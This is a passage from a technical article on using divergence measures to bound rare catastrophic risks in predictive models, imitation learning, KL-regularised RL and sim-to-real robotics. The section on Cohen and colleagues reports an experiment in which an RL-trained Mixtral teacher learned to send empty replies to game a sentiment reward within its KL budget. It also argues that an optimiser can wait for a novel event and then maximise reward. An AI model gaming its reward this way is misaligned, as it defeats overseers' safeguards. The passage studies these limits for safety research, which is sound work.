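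If this predictor approves a million actions, each with a predicted risk of one in a million, the expected number of accidents is at most 3 + 4 × 20.7, or about 86. The total variation bound would allow about 4,550. About 83 of the 86 comes from the second term, which would be the same for a billion actions. That limit might be acceptable if the accidents are dented parcels, but it gives no guarantee against catastrophe.

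### A small average and a large error

The main objection to relying on log loss is that, as an average, it barely changes when a model badly misjudges a rare event. Of the two drone models, the one that exaggerates delays has a KL divergence of 0.011 nats, and the one that understates crashes a thousandfold has a KL divergence of 0.0059 nats. A developer who chose the model with the lower log loss would choose the dangerous one, as would a regulator using total variation.

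Testing may not reveal the mistake. The dangerous model adds the missing crash probability to "on time", so its log loss on every flight that doesn't crash is no higher than the true distribution's. A test of 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of containing no crash, and the dangerous model then scores better than the true distribution.

Other scoring rules have a related problem. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, as they do with log loss. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts with different tails. Mixing a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into a correct forecast worsens the expected score by at most a constant times λ/(1 − λ). A small enough λ makes this penalty as small as desired, but far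 enough out, the mixture's tail is still heavier than the correct forecast's.

Their construction adds a tail to the forecast, so it errs on the side of caution. Missing a real tail can add just as little to the log loss. Suppose a model predicts that losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, but one loss in a thousand actually comes from a distribution where the chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)². The KL divergence is at most 0.0002 nats. Yet the true probability of a loss above 100 is about one in ten million, while the model gives it a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

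*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens Brehmer and Strokorb's result and casts doubt on whether proper scoring rules are adequate for judging tails. A rule that could only detect whether a forecast's tail was exactly right could not rank imperfect forecasts, and ranking them is the main reason to use a scoring rule. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even with a suitable score, evaluating rare events can take a very large sample.

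Log loss does limit how much can hide in the average. Let B be the set of all outcomes that the model underestimates by a factor of N or more, so that Q(B) ≤ P(B)/N. Applying the two-outcome bound to B gives

KL(P‖Q) ≥ P(B) ln N − P(B)

and therefore

P(B) ≤ KL(P‖Q) / (ln N − 1)

This result comes from Chen and colleagues, who use it to study whether a language model gives enough probability to good answers. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the outcomes that the model underestimates a thousandfold have a combined true probability of at most 0.0017. The bound is nearly tight for the dangerous drone model, whose KL divergence of 0.0059 allows a combined probability of 0.0010, which is the true crash rate.

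KL divergence can also improve while the worst errors grow. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, it fell steadily, but the probability of outcomes the models seriously underestimated sometimes rose.

A low log loss can therefore rule out a catastrophe that the model badly underestimates only if the loss's excess over the entropy of the true distribution is not much larger than the catastrophe's probability. This excess is the KL divergence, and it must be below about 0.000006 nats to ensure that outcomes the model underestimates a thousandfold have a combined probability of at most one in a million. A drone flight's outcome has an entropy of about 0.33 nats, mostly from uncertainty about delays. The developer would have to know that entropy to within a few millionths of a nat to confirm from the log loss that the excess was small enough.

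## Likelihood-ratio bounds and Rényi divergence for rare events

A safety margin that suits rare events has to shrink as the predicted probability shrinks. The multiplicative guarantee from the first section has such a margin:

P(A) ≤ c · Q(A)

If P(x) ≤ c · Q(x) for every outcome x, then P(A) ≤ c · Q(A) for every event A, because summing over the outcomes in A preserves the inequality.

The smallest such c ranks the two drone models correctly, unlike total variation and log loss. It is 1.06 for the model that overestimates delays and 1,000 for the one that underestimates crashes. But the bound allows large errors on common events. With c = 2, a predicted 30% chance could be 60%, and total variation could be as high as ½, so a developer who also cares about common events needs an additive guarantee as well.

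The requirement can also be too strict. For the river model whose centre is one centimetre too low, the ratio P/Q grows with flood height and passes 2 at about 69 metres above the centre. No river will ever rise that high, but because the ratio keeps growing, no finite c satisfies the requirement.

### From the largest ratio to an average

Rényi divergence avoids this problem by averaging a power of the ratio instead of taking its maximum. The guarantee it supports follows from Hölder's inequality, which holds for any α above 1 and any non-negative numbers u and v:

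sum of u·v ≤ (sum of u^α)^(1/α) · (sum of v^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α)

For each outcome in A, let v = Q^((α−1)/α) and u = P/v. The left side is then P(A), and the last sum is Q(A). The remaining sum adds up P^α · Q^(1−α) over the outcomes in A. Extending it to all outcomes can only increase it, and it then equals exp((α−1) · D_α(P‖Q)), where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. Hence

P(A) ≤ (exp(D_α(P‖Q)) · Q(A))^((α−1)/α)

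The table shows the highest true probability this allows when exp(D_α) is 2.

| Order α | Predicted one in a million | Predicted one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | 0.0000074 | 0.000000015 |
| Limit as α grows | 0.000002 | 0.000000002 |

When the predicted probability falls by a factor of a thousand, the limit on the true probability falls by a factor of about 32 at order 2 and about 500 at order 10. With a fixed KL divergence of 0.01 nats, it only halved. However, D_α never decreases as α grows, so keeping exp(D_α) at 2 is a stricter requirement at order 10 than at order 2.

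The formula is crude when the model is very good. Even for a perfect model, with D_α = 0, it allows a one-in-a-million risk to be one in a thousand at order 2. Chi-squared, which equals exp(D_2) − 1, gives a better limit. Write P − Q as (P − Q)/√Q times √Q, add up over A, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality with α = 2):

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(χ² · Q(A))

If the χ² divergence is 0.01, an event with a predicted probability of one in a million has a true probability of at most about one in ten thousand. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the predicted probability. This is better than a fixed margin, but for an event this rare the margin is still far larger than the prediction.

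Treating "A" and "not A" as the only outcomes gives exact limits, as it did for KL divergence. If A has a predicted probability of one in a million, guaranteeing that its true probability is at most two in a million requires a KL divergence of at most 0.00000039 nats. The Rényi divergence can be as high as 0.00011 at order 10 and 0.038 at order 20. The river model's KL divergence of 0.00005 is too high for the guarantee, but its order-20 divergence of 0.001 is well below the limit.

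### Why rare events need more than KL divergence

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, trace the weakness of KL divergence to the inequality behind many of its guarantees. For any function g of the outcome,

E_P[g] ≤ ln E_Q[e^g] + KL(P‖Q)

The left side is an ordinary average, while the right side contains the average of an exponential. For rare events, relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones, so it is natural to bound ln P(A). This is the logarithm of the average of e^g, where g is 0 on A and minus infinity elsewhere. Rényi divergence gives an inequality with averages of exponentials on both sides, and substituting this g into it gives the event bound above.

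The difference is clearest when a risk falls exponentially with the size of a system or the length of a run. Suppose each step adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean is 0.1 higher than the model predicts. The KL divergence over n steps is then 0.005n. If the model gives some failure a probability of e^(−0.1n), its prediction after 200 steps is two in a billion, but the KL bound allows a true probability of 6%. The bound is still 5% after 2,000 steps, because the divergence and the logarithm of the predicted probability both change in proportion to n. The tightest Rényi bound on the true probability is six in a million after 200 steps and about 4 × 10⁻⁵³ after 2,000.

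Atar and colleagues give an example using Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose position here has a standard deviation of 1 after one unit of time. The model has no drift, but the true path may drift upwards at a rate of up to 0.1. The rare event is that the path rises above 4 within that unit of time.

| | Chance in a million |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 63 |
| True probability with a drift of 0.1 | 94 |
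| Limit from Rényi divergence, at order 44 | 98 |
| Limit from KL divergence | about 2,000 |
| Limit from total variation | about 40,000 |

The Rényi limit also holds if the drift changes with the path's position, provided it never exceeds 0.1 in either direction.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar failure in Fisher information, which measures how fast KL divergence grows when a model's parameter changes slightly. The standard bound based on Fisher information allows a relative change in an event's probability proportional to 1/√Q(A). For the river's one-in-a-million flood, this allows the probability to rise by 1,000% per centimetre of error in the distribution's centre. The actual rate is about 5%, and the bound the paper proposes instead gives 5.3%.

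Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the pattern in terms of the log ratio, ln(P/Q). KL divergence is the mean of this log ratio under P. Rényi divergences also depend on its variance and higher moments, so they are more sensitive to a small share of outcomes with very large ratios. In their comparisons, the KL limit is tighter for common events, and the Rényi limit is tighter for events rarer than some threshold. They suggest computing both and using the smaller.

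Birrell and colleagues also apply the method to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries. A fitted gamma distribution predicts an average failure rate of 0.00153, where the failure rate is one divided by the lifetime in charge cycles. This average is very sensitive to early failures. The KL inequality gives no limit because the exponential average on its right side is infinite. They therefore assumed that early failures could exceed the fitted curve following a power law, and used an estimated KL divergence of 0.074 nats to set the size of the excess. Under this assumption, the true average failure rate is at most 0.00194. A second assumed pattern gives a limit of 0.00198. Both limits depend on the assumed pattern, since the data contain few early failures and so provide very little evidence about that tail.

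### When the distance is infinite

The likelihood-ratio bound, chi-squared divergence and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are infinite, as KL divergence is, when the model assigns zero probability to an event with positive true probability. They can also be infinite when the model assigns positive probability to every such event and KL divergence is small.

Suppose a model predicts that losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, but the true distribution is exponential with a mean of 2. KL divergence is 0.31 nats, while chi-squared and every Rényi divergence of order 2 or more are infinite. The infinite values are justified because the true probability of exceeding any threshold is the square root of the predicted one, so a loss with a predicted probability of one in a million has a true probability of one in a thousand. In the previous section's example of a heavy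 tail that contributes one loss in a thousand, KL divergence was also small, at most 0.0002 nats, but every Rényi divergence above order 1 is infinite.

An infinite value gives no guarantee and does not show whether the error matters. A drone model that rules out one harmless delivery time gets the same value as one that rules out crashes. Birrell and colleagues consider a fixed limit on the ratio untenable in many applications, because it requires the true tail to fall at least as fast as the model's. Developers can mix 1% of a broad distribution into the model to limit log loss. This also makes c at most 100 times the largest ratio of P to the broad distribution, so it helps only if that distribution covers the true tail.

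### An imitator with a built-in ratio bound

It may not be possible to estimate these ratios from data, but a designer can sometimes build a bound on them into a system instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) does this for a system that learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a human expert. Here P describes what happens when the imitator acts, and Q what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The imitator learns while it works, in an environment that never restarts, so it cannot undo a serious mistake.

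The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, its candidates are the models whose probability is at least a fraction β of the combined probability of all models at least as probable. It picks each action with the lowest probability that any candidate assigns to that action. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

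For example, suppose one candidate predicts that a driver will brake with probability 70% and swerve with probability 30%, and another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, swerves with probability 30% and asks for help with probability 10%. If one of the candidates is right, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to pick an action on its own. Counting the times it asks, each action is at most 1.1 times as probable as under the demonstrator. In general, the ratio at each step is at most 1 plus the probability of asking, so if the imitator rarely asks, the probabilities of events stay close to what they would be under the demonstrator.

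Cohen and colleagues prove three results that make this precise. Let w be the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy and N the number of possible actions.

- With probability at least 1 − β/w, the true policy is always among the candidates.
- The cubes of the probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most s = N · (24/w + 12)/β³, so requests for help become rarer.
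- If an event B has probability p under the demonstrator in the first T steps, then the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true policy remains a candidate is at most

T²s / (ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)))³, where R = T²s/(27p)

The results assume that the demonstrator's exact policy is on the list, which must be finite or countable. The bound on B also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The environment can otherwise be anything. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and that they have no general method for estimating w, which is needed to choose β.

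The limit on B goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.5, β = 0.05 and 100 steps, the limit is below 1 only if p is below about 10⁻⁹²³. The chance that the true policy drops off the list adds at most another 10 percentage points. Lowering β reduces that chance but increases s. The guarantee is much better for events that the demonstrator would never cause. These cannot happen while the true policy is on the list, so their total probability is at most β/w. Setting β to one millionth of w keeps that probability to at most one in a million.

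In a simulation, an imitator performed far better than the general limit suggests. It replaced a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent to choose from. In 20 runs with roughly 12,300 requests each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. However, the true policy was always one of the models.

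### Staying close to a model of a trusted policy

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A faulty reward can lead to bad behaviour, so they also penalise KL(π‖β₀), where π is the new policy and β₀ is a base model trained to imitate human text. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) ask whether this penalty keeps π close to τ, the policy of trusted humans.

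Keeping a policy π close to a base model β₀ that imitates humans does not guarantee that π is close to the human distribution τ, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Imitation training makes KL(τ‖β₀) small, and the KL penalty makes KL(π‖β₀) small, but KL(π‖τ) can still be infinite. Suppose the humans never take some action, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.5% but otherwise matches their relative probabilities. If π copies the base model, then KL(π‖β₀) is zero and KL(τ‖β₀) is about 0.005 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under τ.

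An optimiser can make this much worse. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For any policy it considers, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second policy has at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the first one's weight, and past data cannot lower that ratio because both policies fit the data equally well. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward forever, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. The divergence is small if the event, the reward and the target level of performance are all simple to describe.

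More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent's design capped its total KL divergence from the base policy, also Mixtral, over each 256-token conversation. They did three runs with a cap of 20 nats and four with a cap of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

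When allowed a total divergence of 20 nats from the original model, the teacher agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few empty replies. After those, silence was the likely continuation, so further empty replies added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total divergence limit, so a low average divergence per token gives little reassurance.

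Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, and infer that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data. They judged this frequency to be low but did not measure it. The experiment also did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward.

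Even if the base model imitated the trusted policy perfectly, a KL budget of 10 nats would let an event with a probability of one in a million under that policy reach a probability of 76%. Total variation would be a worse penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the optimiser raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is the trusted policy. A finite KL budget at least prevents the optimiser from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

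Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true policy is among the candidates, this imitator gives every action a probability no higher than the trusted policy τ does. Each ratio π/τ is therefore at most the ratio of π to the imitator, and KL(π‖τ) is at most the divergence that the developer limits. The agent may have to stop and ask when no action fits its budget, and a tight budget also excludes useful actions that no human would think of. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate the list of candidates, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every plausible version of the demonstrator.

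## Wasserstein distance and how far the outcomes are from the prediction

If a model predicts that a car will stop after exactly 26 metres, the distances in the last three sections give the same value whether the car really stops 1 cm or 100 m further on. The Wasserstein distance is 1 cm in the first case and 100 m in the second.

### Moving probability

Think of P and Q as two piles of sand of equal weight. A transport plan specifies how much sand to carry from each place in Q to each place in P. Such a plan is a coupling, the joint draw of a true outcome X and a predicted outcome Y from the section on total variation. If d(x, y) is the distance between two outcomes, then

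W(P, Q) = the least average of d(X, Y) for any coupling

Total variation is the smallest possible probability that X and Y differ. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart they are. When outcomes are real numbers, it equals the average gap between matching percentiles of P and Q (Gibbs and Su).

A loss L is Lipschitz with constant K if it never changes by more than K per unit of distance. For any coupling,

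E_P[L] − E_Q[L] = E[L(X) − L(Y)] ≤ K · E[d(X, Y)]

The coupling with the least average distance gives the best limit, and swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction:

|E_P[L] − E_Q[L]| ≤ K · W

If damage rises by at most $5,000 for each extra metre and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 m, the error in expected damage is at most $50. Total variation would give a limit on this error only if the damage had a maximum.

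No smaller limit holds for every such loss. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, W equals the largest gap in expectations over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is why Wasserstein distance is an integral probability metric. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains the idea with a contractor who offers to buy the sand at its origins and sell it back at its destinations. The owner accepts only if the price difference between any two places is never more than the cost of carrying sand between them, so the prices form a Lipschitz function. The contractor's maximum profit equals the owner's minimum transport cost.

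### When a small shift should count as small

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an example in which an action randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the model gets the amount slightly wrong. Suppose a robot starts at a known position and actually moves 1 m left or right with equal probability.

| Size of move in the model | KL(P‖Q) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
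|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 m | infinite | 1 | 0.01 m |
| 2 m | infinite | 1 | 1 m |
| 10 m | infinite | 1 | 9 m |

Only Wasserstein distance distinguishes a good model from a useless one. Asadi and colleagues argue that this advantage matters most when outcomes have many dimensions, because the true distribution then usually lies on a thin surface within the outcome space. A robot's joints, for example, can reach only some combinations of positions. If the model's predictions lie on a slightly displaced surface, the two distributions may barely overlap, and total variation is then close to 1 even for an excellent model.

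Wasserstein distance is a sensible choice when a model is slightly wrong almost everywhere and the loss rises gradually with the error. In the earlier dam example, total variation is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.5 mm.

### Safety limits are steps

Under many safety requirements, the loss jumps at a limit. Suppose the car must stop within 30 m. The loss is 0 up to 30 m and 1 beyond it, so like the seller's revenue in the first section, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the model predicts a stop at exactly 29.995 m and the car always stops at 30.005 m, W is only 0.01 m, but the predicted probability of a violation is 0 and the true probability is 1.

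*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) derives the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance W of a sample. Constructing it means moving the safe outcomes nearest to the unsafe set across the boundary first and leaving those too far away where they are. Moving a share p of the probability over a distance r adds p · r to the average movement, which cannot exceed W, so at most W/r of the probability can cross a gap of width r.

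A buffer turns this into a guarantee. Let A be the violation, and widen A by r to include every outcome within r of it. Draw X and Y from the coupling with the least average distance. If X is in A, then either Y is in the widened set or X and Y are more than r apart. A non-negative quantity with an average of W exceeds r with probability at most W/r, which is Markov's inequality. Hence

P(A) ≤ Q(A widened by r) + W/r

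Gibbs and Su use the same argument to compare Wasserstein distance with another metric.

Suppose the predicted stopping distance is normal with a mean of 26 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, and W is 0.01 m. The predicted chance of passing 30 m is 0.003%.

| Buffer r | Predicted chance of entering the buffer or passing 30 m | W/r | Limit on the true chance of passing 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.005% | 10% | 10.005% |
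| 1 m | 0.135% | 1% | 1.135% |

The wider buffer works better here because the model rarely predicts a stop in the last metre. If the predicted mean were 28.5 m, the 0.1 m buffer would work better, giving a limit of 18% compared with 32% for the 1 m buffer. A developer can compute the limit for many buffers and use the lowest, but with a mean of 26 m even the best buffer, about 1.2 m, gives a limit of 1.09%.

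This is far from enough for a rare catastrophe. To bring W/r down to one in a million with a 1 m buffer, W must be at most a thousandth of a millimetre. With W at 0.01 m, the buffer would have to be 10 km wide.

The limit is so weak because very different errors can have the same average. W is 0.01 m if every stop is 1 cm longer than predicted. It is also 0.01 m if one stop in a hundred is 1 m longer, or if the brakes fail once in 10,000 stops and the car travels an extra 100 m.

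Random variation in the world can make the collision probability rise gradually with stopping distance instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Suppose the car has to avoid an obstacle whose position is normally distributed around 30 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and is independent of the braking. Each extra metre of stopping distance raises the collision probability by at most 80 percentage points, so with W at 0.01 m, the error in that probability is at most 0.8 percentage points, without any buffer. More generally, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that Wasserstein distance limits total variation once sufficiently smooth noise has been added to both distributions. The noise has to exist in the real world, and the model has to describe it correctly.

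### Limiting the largest movement

Instead of the average movement, a developer can limit the largest. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is, as Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, puts it, "the minimum largest move" needed to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most r, some coupling always keeps X and Y within r of each other, and the extra term disappears:

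P(A) ≤ Q(A widened by r)

If no stop has to move by more than 0.01 m, the true chance of passing 30 m is at most the predicted chance of passing 29.99 m, which is 33 in a million. The predicted chance of passing 30 m is 32 in a million.

This guarantee is excellent for rare events, but few models can meet it. One missed brake failure raises the distance to 100 m, however unlikely the failure is. Even a slight error in the spread can make the distance infinite. If the true standard deviation is 1.01 m instead of the predicted 1 m, the average movement is only 0.008 m, but the gap between matching percentiles grows without limit in the tail. The requirement suits errors with a hard physical limit, such as those of a sensor that is never more than a centimetre out.

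A compromise is to let a small share ρ of the probability move anywhere, while the rest moves by at most r. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses this two-part description for the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, and *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses that distance to keep prediction intervals reliable when conditions change. The guarantee is

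P(A) ≤ Q(A widened by r) + ρ

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, for a given r, the smallest possible ρ equals the largest value of P(A) − Q(A widened by r) over all events A, so no smaller margin works for every event. If only one stop in a million has to move by more than 0.1 m, the chance of passing 30 m is at most 49 in a million. With the same buffer, the upper bound was 10% when we knew only that W was 0.01 m.

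Engineers can also try to bound the movement directly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a deterministic model's prediction and the average next state of a noisy system. The bound holds for every state and control input at once, with a chosen level of confidence. Because it covers only the average, it does not limit how far noise can move any single outcome.

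### The average of the worst cases

A developer worried about rare, severe losses may care less about crossing a limit than about the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. A formula due to the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev expresses it with a threshold t:

CVaR(L) = the least value, for any t, of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α

If L has Lipschitz constant K, so does max(L − t, 0), and its average therefore differs by at most K · W between P and Q. Let t be the best threshold under Q. It may not be the best under P, so

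CVaR under P ≤ t + E_P[max(L − t, 0)]/α ≤ CVaR under Q + K · W/α

*Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) proves this for investment losses in the same way. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) lists other risk measures that Wasserstein distance controls, including averages that give worse cases more weight.

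The bound cannot be improved in general. As *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows, a shift of size W can change CVaR by exactly W/α when the loss is the outcome itself. The worst shift leaves all other cases alone and makes the worst fraction α worse by W/α each. For the car, with W at 0.01 m:

| Worst fraction α | Largest error in its average stopping distance |
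|---|---|
| All cases | 0.01 m |
| 5% | 0.2 m |
| 1% | 1 m |
| 0.01% | 100 m |
| One in a million | 10 km |

The missed brake failure reaches the bound in the fourth row. That bound is useful for the worst 5% of stops, but for the worst one in a million it allows an error far larger than any car could produce.

If some of the probability can move anywhere, as with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, CVaR can rise without limit unless we add another assumption. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) assumes a cap on the average of some power of the loss. Even if the mean squared loss is at most 100, moving one outcome in 10,000 can raise the average of the worst 1% by 10.

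### Which outcomes count as close

Each of these guarantees depends on how we measure the distance between outcomes, and some natural ways of measuring it barely separate a fatal outcome from a harmless one. If we measure it in metres, for example, a lorry that misses a cyclist by 10 cm is close to one that hits the cyclist.

The problem is worse for models that predict video. Suppose the distance between two images is the average difference in brightness per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a distant pedestrian might fill 20 by 50 pixels. Erasing the pedestrian changes the image by at most 0.0005, while making the whole image slightly brighter can easily change it by 0.01. A model that always predicted an empty road would look about twenty times better than one that showed every pedestrian but got the brightness wrong.

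The Lipschitz guarantee still holds here, but it is useless. A loss that is 1 when a pedestrian is present and 0 otherwise has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2,000. With a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, the upper bound on the error in the probability of a pedestrian is therefore at least 20, but that error can never exceed 1.

One remedy is to define the distance between two outcomes as the difference in their losses, which gives the loss a Lipschitz constant of 1. But if the loss counts only repair costs, an injured pedestrian adds nothing to the distance. Setting the distance between any two different outcomes to 1 instead turns Wasserstein distance into total variation. This covers harms nobody named, but it again treats an error of a centimetre the same as one of a hundred metres.

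A developer who can name the catastrophe can combine the two by adding a surcharge M to the distance between any catastrophic outcome and any other outcome. The yes-or-no loss for the catastrophe A then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/M. If W′ is the Wasserstein distance with the surcharge,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ W′/M

For the car that stops at 30.005 m instead of 29.995 m, adding 100 m for crossing the limit raises the distance from 0.01 m to 100.01 m. The margin is still additive, however, so a useful bound on the probability of a rare catastrophe still requires a very small W′/M.

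Another option is to compare features that a neural network extracts from each video, as the Fréchet video distance does. The network's training then determines which differences affect the distance.

### From simulated robots to real ones

Robot builders often train a policy in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and then run it on a real machine. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction or motor strength, in the hope that the policy will also work on the real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wasserstein bound to make this transfer safer.

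The safety requirement is a budget for expected total cost, with later costs discounted by γ per step. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost as a function of the robot's state. At each step, duality limits the effect of a wrong next-state prediction to K times the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. Adding up these effects gives

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γK/(1 − γ)) · average W

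The last average is over the simulators and the states that the policy visits in them. (How errors build up over many steps is the subject of a later section.)

A policy can be unsafe despite a small Wasserstein distance if its simulated cost already uses the whole budget. An example from As and colleagues has two actions, and the state with the highest reward is also the costly one. Suppose the budget allows a 60% chance of reaching that state. In every simulator, the first action has a 60% chance of reaching it and the second has a 50% chance, but the real chances are 70% and 60%. Every prediction is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the true distribution, but ordinary training picks the first action, whose real 70% chance exceeds the budget.

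SPiDR guards against this by adding a penalty to the cost during training. Nobody can compute the ideal penalty without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. It runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state and action, computes the variance of their predictions for each component of the next state, and multiplies the sum of these variances by a weight λ.

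The safety proof holds if this penalty is at least as large as the ideal one. As and colleagues show that disagreement can bound the Wasserstein error, up to a remainder, under several assumptions:

- Expected future cost is Lipschitz in the state for every policy, in the simulators and in reality.
- The possible states lie within a bounded region.
- The simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread.
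- The real dynamics, and each simulator, are within a small KL divergence of the simulators' average.

The last assumption brings back the difficulty that Wasserstein distance was supposed to avoid, because the KL divergence is infinite if reality is slightly displaced from everything the simulators can produce. If all the simulators share a mistake, their predictions can be close together and still be wrong. The sum of variances also depends on units, since expressing an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its variance by about 3,300.

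As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. SPiDR kept within the cost budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. Setting a stricter budget in simulation, even a budget of zero, also failed on the real car because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met it.

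The Go1 completed every trial without falling when trained with SPiDR, but followed its commands in only about 12% of trials with RAMU, a competing robust method. RAMU trained on a single simulator without randomisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SPiDR's penalty. Comparing SPiDR with ordinary domain randomisation is more informative because the two differ mainly in the penalty.

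In six simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch between training and testing, SPiDR always stayed within budget, and its penalty always exceeded the actual gap in cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid. In a separate test, the policy received only images, but the penalty used the simulator's true physical states, which avoided measuring distance in pixels.

The experiments do not fully match the theory, because the Lipschitz assumption generally fails on the Go1. The cost there is 1 whenever a joint enters the outer part of its range and 0 otherwise, so the expected future cost also jumps at that boundary unless a change in later costs cancels the jump.

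As and colleagues also chose λ partly on the real machines, starting with a large value and lowering it until the real cost was close to the budget. They argue that a large enough starting value makes even the first run safe, but choosing that value requires prior knowledge of how accurate the simulator is.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to a specific policy in the environment where it will run. Before deploying a new policy, their method estimates its cost from recorded runs of an older policy already known to be safe. It reweights those runs by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, which the developer can compute exactly. Their guarantee requires a known upper limit on the product of these ratios along each run, but no limit on the distance between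 the simulator and reality. A poor simulator only increases the amount of real data needed to approve a policy.

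## Distances that check only chosen losses or decisions

Total variation limits the error for every bounded loss, and Wasserstein distance limits it for every loss that changes gradually. Most of those losses are irrelevant to the decision at hand. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, compare 118 measures and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to protect a few known decisions, a developer can use an integral probability metric with a smaller set of functions F. A limit on this distance is easier for models to meet, but it leaves more losses unchecked.

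### Thresholds on one quantity

Kolmogorov distance is the largest error, over all thresholds t, in the predicted probability that a single quantity is at most t. In the earlier dam example, where the model predicted whole millimetres and the true levels fell halfway between them, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.001, while total variation is 1.

The guarantee extends to any loss L that only rises with the quantity, from 0 up to a maximum of B. The expected loss is the probability that L exceeds s, added up over all s from 0 to B. "L exceeds s" is the same event as the quantity passing some threshold, so each of these probabilities is wrong by at most the Kolmogorov distance d_K, and

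|E_P[L] − E_Q[L]| ≤ B · d_K

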